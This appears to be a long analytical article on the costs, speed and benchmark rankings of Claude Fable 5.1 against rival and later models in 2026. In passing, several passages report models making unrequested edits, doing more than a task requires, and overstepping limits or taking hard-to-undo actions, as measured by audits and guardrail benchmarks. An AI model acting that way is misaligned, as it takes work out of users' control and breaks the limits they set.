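Oz writes in *How to Cut Claude Token Costs* that the bill grows with the square of the session's length, but strictly this applies only to rereading. A session of 200 calls would reread about 60 million tokens, four times as many as a session of 100 calls, but would add only twice as much new text.

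At the normal input price, 15 million tokens would cost $150. Caching avoids most of that. Anthropic charges once to store new text, at $12.50 per million tokens for five minutes or $20 for an hour, and then charges the much lower cache-read price when later calls reuse it.

The discount applies only while the stored text is available and the start of the transcript hasn't changed. Claude Fast warns that editing an earlier message restarts the cache. A slow test suite could also leave more than five minutes between calls, long enough for the stored text to expire. Storing a 300,000-token transcript again on Fable 5.1 costs $3.75, as much as 15 million tokens of cache reads.

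### A worked example

The table prices a session of 100 calls, using the five-minute cache and the rates in Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026).

| | Tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | 15 million | $15.00 | $3.75 | $7.50 |
| Cache writes | 300,000 | $3.75 | $3.75 | $1.88 |
| Output | 200,000 | $10.00 | $10.00 | $5.00 |
| Total | | $28.75 | $17.50 | $14.38 |

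Fable 5.1 costs 39% less than Fable 5 in this example, which is consistent with Anthropic's estimate that it saves about 25% for typical use and up to about 45% for highly agentic work. Anthropic based the estimate on traffic from August, before the release, and may have just applied the new price to Fable 5's token counts. If so, the estimate excludes any change in how many tokens the new model uses.

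For the same number of tokens, Opus 5 is 18% cheaper than Fable 5.1. Opus 5's output and cache writes cost half as much, but its cache reads cost twice as much, so its price advantage shrinks as the session gets longer. If each call adds the same amount of text, Fable 5.1 becomes cheaper after about 183 calls. By then, the transcript would be about 550,000 tokens, which fits in the context window, though many developers would have compacted it earlier.

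Fable 5.1 can also be cheaper in a shorter session if it uses fewer tokens. It would match Opus 5's $14.38 with 18% fewer tokens of every kind, and with a third fewer it would cost about $11.70. Making fewer calls saves even more because it also keeps the transcript shorter. If Fable 5.1 made 84 calls instead of 100, it would cost slightly less than Opus 5.

Anthropic has since priced Fable 5.2 at $8 for input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cache reads, a fifth less in each case. If cache writes fell by the same proportion, the session would cost $14.00. Tasks can still be expensive. On CursorBench 4.1, Cursor lists Fable 5.2 at $17.84 per task at extra-high effort and $48.11 at max.

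### How many tokens the model uses

Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) makes the best case for Fable 5.1, using the average cost of a FrontierCode task at medium effort.

| | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cached tokens read | 3 million | 4.5 million |
| Other input tokens | 70,000 | 85,000 |
| Output tokens | 21,000 | 26,000 |
| Cost per task | $2.68 | $3.51 |

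Fable 5 cost $5.84 per task, $3.16 more than Fable 5.1. Cheaper cache reads account for $2.31 of the difference, and the rest is presumably because Fable 5.1 uses fewer tokens. Cognition expects users of its agent, Devin, to save only 10–25% on real work, perhaps because Devin also uses other models.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found the opposite at max effort. On its Intelligence Index, which combines tests of coding, office work and academic knowledge, Fable 5.1 cost $3.76 per task, 20% more than Fable 5. Cheaper cache reads cut its cost by about $1.40 per task, or 27%, but Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, which more than cancelled the saving.

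That comparison uses the same effort setting for both models, but their scores differ. At max effort, Fable 5.1 scored 66 and Fable 5 scored 62. At extra-high effort, Fable 5.1 scored 65 and cost $2.72, less than the $3.14 that Fable 5 cost at max. At high effort, it matched Fable 5's 62 for $1.43, according to figures from the same index in *Fable 5.1 vs Fable 5* (Bray, 2026). A customer can therefore match Fable 5's best results for less than half the price, but one who switches to Fable 5.1 and stays at max effort may pay more.

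Bray also had each of the three Claude models build the same app twice at high effort for Firecrawl, which sells web data tools to developers. All six builds passed its tests.

| Average of two builds | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 32 | 32 | 85 |
| Cached tokens read | 2.1 million | 2.1 million | 12.9 million |
| Output tokens | 58,949 | 79,068 | 153,205 |
| Time | 16 minutes | 18 minutes | 38 minutes |
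| Cost | $6.88 | $7.00 | $11.83 |

Bray says the cheaper cache reads cut the bill by 15–30%. That figure appears to compare the new price with the old price for the same tokens, because the Fable 5.1 builds cost slightly more than the Fable 5 builds. Fable 5.1 produced more output, which again cancelled the discount.

Opus 5 cost more on this open-ended job because it took far more turns. On three short, precisely specified prompts, Fable 5.1 cost 1.75 to 2.75 times as much as Opus 5, because there was little earlier text to reread and Fable 5.1's output price is higher. Two builds per model are too few for a reliable average. Even when Bray ran one prompt three times on the same model, the output ranged from 2,744 to 3,980 tokens.

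The low price of cache reads also doesn't limit how many tokens an agent uses. Klaassen used 1.8 billion tokens in one day at Every. At list price, those would cost $450 if they were all cache reads, or about $1,560 with the mix of tokens that Cognition measured.

### Score against cost at each effort setting

Anthropic published charts that plot each model's score against its average cost per task, with one point for each effort setting. Each model's points form a curve, and a better model's curve is higher or further to the left. The cost axis is logarithmic, so the distance from $10 to $20 is the same as from $20 to $40. The curves are more useful to a buyer than a table of top scores because they show what it costs to reach a given score.

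#### Terminal-Bench-Science

Claude Fast reads the following values from Anthropic's chart for Terminal-Bench-Science. The costs are approximate.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, low | about 26% | $11 | $42 |
| Fable 5.1, high | about 40% | $20 | $50 |
| Fable 5, max | 24.7% | $44 | $178 |

Fable 5.1 at its lowest effort setting did about as well as Fable 5 at its highest, for a quarter of the cost. Their scores differed by 1.3 points, which is well within the margin of error. The price cut alone cannot explain the savings, since only cache reads became 75% cheaper. Fable 5.1 must also have used far fewer tokens at low effort.

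At max effort, Fable 5.1 scored much lower on the public leaderboard than in Anthropic's test. If its low-effort score fell in the same proportion, it would be about 20%, still close to Fable 5's 21.4% on the leaderboard. The large saving therefore does not depend on Anthropic's higher scores.

#### The coding benchmarks

Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1 cost roughly half as much per FrontierCode task as Fable 5 at low, medium and high effort, and about 30% less at the two higher settings. It also cost less than Opus 5 from low to high effort. But Fable 5.1 scored slightly better than Fable 5 only at low and medium effort, so only those settings gave an equal or better result at about half the cost.

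The saving on CursorBench 3.2 was similar. At max effort, Fable 5.1 scored 2.9 points more than Fable 5 for a little over half the cost. The table compares Fable 5.1 at medium effort with other models at settings that scored about the same. The figures for the other models are Cursor's.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, medium | 68.0% | $3.53 |
| Opus 5, high | 66.7% | $3.91 |
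| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 67.2% | $5.69 |
| Fable 5, extra-high | 68.4% | $11.73 |

The later CursorBench 4.0 has longer tasks. Cursor lists both Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 at every effort setting.

| Effort | Fable 5.1 score | Fable 5.1 cost | Opus 5 score | Opus 5 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 45.1% | $5.44 | 40.7% | $4.87 |
| Medium | 46.8% | $7.05 | 43.3% | $6.94 |
| High | 49.2% | $9.08 | 44.7% | $9.00 |
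| Extra-high | 51.6% | $13.01 | 46.1% | $11.43 |
| Max | 51.8% | $17.28 | 46.6% | $11.95 |

Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 cost almost the same to run at medium and high effort, even though Fable 5.1's list prices for input and output are twice as high. At medium effort, Fable 5.1 matched Opus 5's best score for 41% less. Running Fable 5.1 at max effort cost a third more than at extra-high effort and raised its score by only 0.2 points. Anthropic used max effort for most of its headline scores.

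These results weaken the cost argument for starting with Opus 5 on long coding jobs, but they don't apply to all work. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude Opus 5*, which uses a newer version of the Intelligence Index, Opus 5 at low effort cost $1.10 per task, less than half the $2.37 for Fable 5.1's cheapest setting. Opus 5 also scored lower, 39 against 47, but that may be good enough for simple jobs.

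### Is Fable 5.1 fast or slow?

Reports about speed conflict, partly because they measure different things. Shipper called Fable 5.1 about twice as fast as Opus 5. In Every's test of its Slack assistant, with both models at medium effort, Fable 5.1 took about 60% as long as Opus 5, making it roughly 1.7 times as fast. In a separate editing test, it took less than half as long. But Anthropic labels Fable 5.1 "Slower" and Opus 5 "Moderate", while noting that actual speed depends on effort and on the length of the prompt and answer. On Bray's three short prompts, Fable 5.1 took between 4% and 61% longer than Opus 5.

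Artificial Analysis' comparison helps reconcile these results. Both models produced text at a similar rate, about 54 to 66 tokens per second for Fable 5.1 and 54 to 57 for Opus 5. The table appears to show, in seconds, the wait before an answer begins and the average time for a whole task.

| Effort | Wait, Fable 5.1 | Wait, Opus 5 | Whole task, Fable 5.1 | Whole task, Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
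| Low | 7 | 3 | 252 | 165 |
| Medium | 9 | 5 | 323 | 314 |
| High | 26 | 16 | 432 | 518 |
| Extra-high | 165 | 27 | 622 | 724 |
| Max | 312 | 63 | 751 | 804 |

Fable 5.1 took longer to start answering at every setting, which may be why Anthropic labels it slower. Someone asking short questions would notice the delay. But over a whole task, it was clearly slower only at low effort, and at high effort it was 17% faster.

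Fable 5.1's speed advantage is larger when the two models perform about equally well. Fable 5.1 at low effort scored 47 in about four minutes, while Opus 5 needed high effort and nearly nine minutes to score 48. In Kryukov and Petrov's Ruby on Rails test, where both models passed the same number of runs, Fable 5.1 was about 1.8 times as fast. Shipper's "twice as fast" therefore reasonably describes some agent work, but not short requests.

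CodeRabbit's slower reviews do not contradict this, because CodeRabbit compared Fable 5.1 with Fable 5, not Opus 5. The reviews may have been slower because Fable 5.1 reasoned longer. It used 60% more reasoning tokens than Fable 5 in Bray's tests at max effort. Neither Fable model was consistently faster, since Fable 5.1 was about 20% faster than Fable 5 on the Rails tasks but slightly slower in Bray's app builds.

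## How it compares with rival and later models

By most independent measures, Fable 5.1 was the strongest model on general sale when it came out, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had matched it by 9 September 2026. On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, a cheaper model that scored higher than both. In coding, Fable 5.1's lead over Opus 5 was small from the start, and whether it beat Astra depended on the harness and the version of the test.

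### The standing on 1 September

Artificial Analysis tests AI models and doesn't sell any, though it relied on Anthropic for early access to Fable 5.1. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of about ten tests. On launch day, it ranked Fable 5.1 first on the index with a score of 66, ahead of Opus 5 (63), Fable 5 (62) and GPT-5.6 Sol (61), with each model at max effort.

Most of the index does not test programming. In the versions that Artificial Analysis introduced over the following days, coding counts for 20%, split equally between Terminal-Bench and SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems. Agent tasks (mostly office work) count for 30%, general knowledge and document reading for another 30%, and science for 20%. A model could therefore lead by three points overall without being better at coding. Fable 5.1 did lead on both coding tests on 1 September, but only narrowly.

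Fable 5.1 had almost no lead over Opus 5 on long office tasks. On GDPval-AA, a test of these tasks, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 an Elo rating of 1,853 and Opus 5 a rating of 1,824, based on side-by-side comparisons of models' work. On the usual Elo scale, a 29-point gap means a judge would prefer Fable 5.1's work about 54% of the time. Its 130-point lead over Fable 5 would correspond to about 68%.

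Fable 5.1's lead on AI research tasks was also modest. Vals AI's RSI Index has five tasks in which a model does research and development on language models without help. Vals AI reported on 4 September that Fable 5.1 had taken first place from Opus 5, with 35.0% to 32.1%. It led on four of the five tasks and cost about a fifth less to run. Five tasks are too few to show that a three-point lead reflects a real difference, but the result is consistent with METR's view that the model was strongest on this kind of work.

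The leading models were already close together before Fable 5.1. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI put Fable 5 at 162.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, at 161.7. Each score has an uncertainty of about plus or minus three points. Anthropic's version of the index uses a different scale.

Small gaps like these are hard to interpret because two testers can get very different results for the same model. On the old Terminal-Bench 2.1, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 91.4% and Vals AI gave it 85.0%. When Vals AI counted every task with a fallback as a failure, the score dropped to 79.0%. This 12-point range is wider than most of the gaps between rival models. Fallback models wrote about 4% of the output across Artificial Analysis' index.

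### How GPT-6 Astra drew level

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of Fable 5.1, and Artificial Analysis at first ranked Astra lower. OODA Loop, a technology news site, quotes the original assessment, in which Astra scored 67 on the Coding Agent Index, behind Fable 5.1 and roughly equal to Opus 5, Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3. On the separate Intelligence Index, Astra did about as well as the older GPT-5.6 Sol.

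Artificial Analysis then replaced some of the tests, twice in nine days.

| Model | Version 4.1, 1 September | Version 4.3, by 9 September |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 |
| GPT-6 Astra | similar to GPT-5.6 Sol | 53 |
| Opus 5 | 63 | 51 |
| Fable 5 | 62 | 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 |

Every score fell because the new tests were harder, so the same model went from 66 to 53. More importantly, the gaps between models changed, even though the models themselves did not. Astra had almost no lead over Sol in the first assessment, then led by four points on version 4.2 and by six on version 4.3.

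Artificial Analysis (2026) said on 4 September that it had been planning a new index for months but had held back changes to keep scores stable during the big launches. It acted because the best models were improving so quickly. The timing was awkward, in the same week as two rival launches, but the change had a good technical reason, because tests such as Terminal-Bench 2.1 could no longer separate the best models. The new version also gave more weight to private tests, which models can't have seen in training. The tie on version 4.3 is therefore better evidence than Fable 5.1's earlier lead, but the change also shows that a gap of a few points can depend on which ten tests the index includes.

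Fable 5.1 still led on version 4.2, so it held first place alone for between three and eight days. It then shared first place with Astra until 22 September.

### Astra and Fable 5.1 on coding

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) also reports a tie on a revised Coding Agent Index, with Astra and Fable 5.1 both scoring 62, followed by Opus 5 with 60, Sol with 55 and Muse Spark 1.3 with 54. Muse Spark had been roughly level with Astra on the old version.

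The index appears to be a simple average of three tests: Terminal-Bench 4.0, DeepSWE and SWE-Atlas-QnA, which tests the ability to answer questions about codebases. Astra, OpenAI's newer model, scored 56%, 68% and 62%, which average exactly 62%. It did much better than Sol on Terminal-Bench but slightly worse on DeepSWE, 68% against 72%.

Each model in this index runs in its own company's harness, Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, so the scores compare the products that programmers use. For the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 under the same conditions for every model. It switched these runs to mini-SWE-agent, the minimal harness from ProgramBench, according to its post on version 4.3. The table shows both kinds of result. The Claude scores in the last column are from the public leaderboard, and the OpenAI scores are from the Coding Agent Index.

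| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Same harness for all | Own company's harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 56% |
| Fable 5.1 | 52.0% | 57.9% |
| Opus 5 | 49.0% | 53.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39.9% | 37% |

In the shared harness, Astra led Fable 5.1 by seven points. When each model ran in its own company's harness, Fable 5.1 led by about two points. Both Claude models scored about five or six points higher in Claude Code than in the shared harness, while both OpenAI models scored about three points lower in Codex.

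None of these differences is large enough to be certain. Artificial Analysis ran the 66 tasks three times each, which gives a standard error of about 3.5 points for each score and five points for the difference between two models, so Astra's seven-point lead is only about 1.4 standard errors. The columns also come from different testers, and Opus 5 ran one step below max effort on the public leaderboard. But all four models' scores shifted in Claude Code's favor, so a developer choosing between Astra in Codex and Fable 5.1 in Claude Code should not expect the seven-point gap.

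At max effort, Astra cost $7.09 per task on the Coding Agent Index, about 40% less than Fable 5.1's implied cost of roughly $12. Astra also used fewer tokens than any other agent in the index. Getting the same overall score for much less money is a strong argument for using Codex for daily programming.

### Astra and Fable 5.1 on long agent tasks

Astra's efficiency seems to hurt its results on some long jobs. On GDPval-AA, where models produce finished professional documents, Astra averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 60 for Fable 5.1 and 45 for Astra's predecessor, Sol. Astra's rating was about 45 points below Sol's. Artificial Analysis does not attribute the drop to the shorter runs, but an agent that stops early has fewer chances to check and improve its work.

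AA-Briefcase is closer to a long project, with 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks. An agent has thousands of source files to search and can take up to 500 turns on each task. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 came first, ahead of Astra. According to Artificial Analysis, models start each task without their own earlier work. Doing well therefore depends on finding the right material in a large collection, and the results do not show whether a model can keep a project on course for weeks.

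Astra had its clearest win on AutomationBench, in which agents carry out business workflows across simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Astra completed every objective without breaking any of the task's guardrails on 41.6% of the 657 tasks, compared with 32.1% for Fable 5.1 and 28.3% for Opus 5. The gap between Astra and Fable 5.1 is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tasks are short, with a limit of 50 turns, but a model that finishes more of its work and respects limits is also easier to leave unattended.

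These results suggest that Fable 5.1 was the better choice for work that rewards persistence and Astra for well-defined jobs. That fits users' reports that Fable 5.1 tends to keep going and to do more than the task requires. However, the evidence is from office work, and the pattern might not hold for a day of programming.

The two models' scores were further apart on the next major version of the index. On version 5.0, Artificial Analysis gave Fable 5.1 50 points at extra-high effort and 49 at max. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* later listed Astra at 57. The two pages may use slightly different releases of version 5, but that is unlikely to explain a seven-point gap. The choice of tests is probably part of the reason again. Version 5 dropped SciCode, where Fable 5.1 had beaten Astra, and GDPval-AA, where Astra had done worse than its predecessor. It also raised coding's share of the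 index to 25%, most of it from FrontierCode 2.0, a successor to the benchmark that had penalised Fable 5.1's unrequested edits.

### Opus 5.5: the same level for less

Another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, ended Fable 5.1's lead. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the new model "performs at the level of Claude Fable 5.1 on most work". Opus 5.5 belongs to the tier below Fable, and its input and output tokens cost 60% less. The 100-call session priced in the previous section would cost $8.50 with Opus 5.5, about half as much as with Fable 5.1, if both used the same number of tokens.

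Independent results favoured Opus 5.5 more than Anthropic's own summary did. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* lists a score of 58, the highest of 212 models, at $5.98 per task. Fable 5.1 scored 53 at $7.63 per task. The scores are closely comparable because both models ran at max effort with fallbacks, but Opus 5.5's comes from version 4.3.2 of the index, which updated two of the office-work tests. Those updates alone are unlikely to explain the five-point lead.

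In *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, Franzen (2026) judged that Opus 5.5's results in Anthropic's launch table "largely exceed" those of Fable 5.1. He wrote that Opus 5.5 did especially well on three coding tests: Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 1.1 Main and CursorBench 4.0. Fable 5.1 was also tested on all three, so the comparison is useful, although Anthropic chose what to include in the table.

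Anthropic's examples of long work are harder to use for comparison. One tester moved 680,000 lines of code to a new system in less than a day, which Anthropic says would have taken a team weeks. Anthropic also asked the model to shorten the loading times of every page in a web app, and it succeeded in 39 of 40 attempts. With so few attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as 13%. Anthropic compared this result with Opus 5, which made smaller improvements and changed how the app behaved. Anthropic gave no figure for Fable 5.1.

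Opus 5.5 also appears safer to run unattended. Anthropic reports that it had the best scores of any model so far on the automated behaviour audit, and that it oversteps its limits or does things that are difficult to undo far less often than other recent models. Anthropic had extended its testing to longer tasks and impossible tasks, so these results are more relevant to unattended runs than those from Fable 5.1's audit.

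Research ability and cybersecurity safeguards changed little. Anthropic rated the model's research ability as equal to that of Mythos 5.1 or slightly higher, and still far from enough to replace its scientists and engineers. It also set the cybersecurity safeguards more cautiously than it wanted to in the long run while it worked on reducing false alarms, so programmers who had hoped to avoid interruptions by moving down a tier may still have encountered them.

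After 22 September, new customers had little reason to choose Fable 5.1 for coding. It still made sense for people who had already tuned their instructions to it or had seen it do better on their own work.

### The releases that followed

Fable 5.1 continued to lose ground over the next ten weeks. On 28 September, Sonnet 5.5, from a still lower tier, reached second place on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis. A day later, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol came close to Astra's score, and on 30 September Gemini 4 Argon returned Google to the top three labs. Coding makes up only a fifth of this general index, so these results are weak evidence about long programming work. In November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, which improved slightly on Gemini 4 Carbon at about 17% lower cost per task.

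Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have replaced Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which had tied in early September. The closest comparison to coding for Anthropic's models is CVE Rediscovery, a security test on which Mythos 5.2 scored 11 points higher than Mythos 5.1. Both Mythos models have looser safeguards, so the gain should reflect the models themselves. But the test covers only the narrow skill of finding known flaws, so it doesn't show how much better Fable 5.2 is at building software. Choosing between OpenAI's two models is simpler for a buyer, because Artificial Analysis now marks GPT-6 Astra as deprecated and suggests GPT-6.2 Astra instead.

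### Open-weight models

The best open-weight models in September (those whose weights anyone can download and run) were two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 from Z.AI and Kimi K3 from Moonshot. Artificial Analysis placed both ahead of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which scored 42 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. Both presumably scored no higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's 47, because the firm's list of leading models ended there. That puts them roughly six to 11 points behind Fable 5.1, and also behind Fable 5.

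They were closer on some agent work. GLM-5.3 scored 62.2% on AutomationBench's main measure, which gives partial credit, compared with about 60% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra led with 68.5%.

GLM-5.3-Flash cost $0.25 per task on the index, so a customer could run it about 30 times for the price of one Fable 5.1 attempt. The extra attempts help when a reliable test can identify a successful one, as in much of ordinary programming. They help less on the hardest jobs, which the cheaper model may fail every time, or when a person has to read all 30 results.

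### Where Fable 5.1 ranks in December 2026

Fable 5.1 probably ranks sixth or lower in general ability. Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra have all ranked above it on the Intelligence Index, and Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are very likely at least as good as the models they replaced. One or more of the Gemini 4 models may also rank above it. Its exact position is uncertain because these results come from different versions of the index.

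Fable 5.1 scores 57.9% on the public Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard for command-line coding, while the best newer models score in the mid-60s. That gap is about half of Fable 5.1's lead over Fable 5, so the model is still capable of serious work. It is now weaker on value, since Opus 5.5 does about as well or better for less, and Fable 5.2 costs a fifth less per token.
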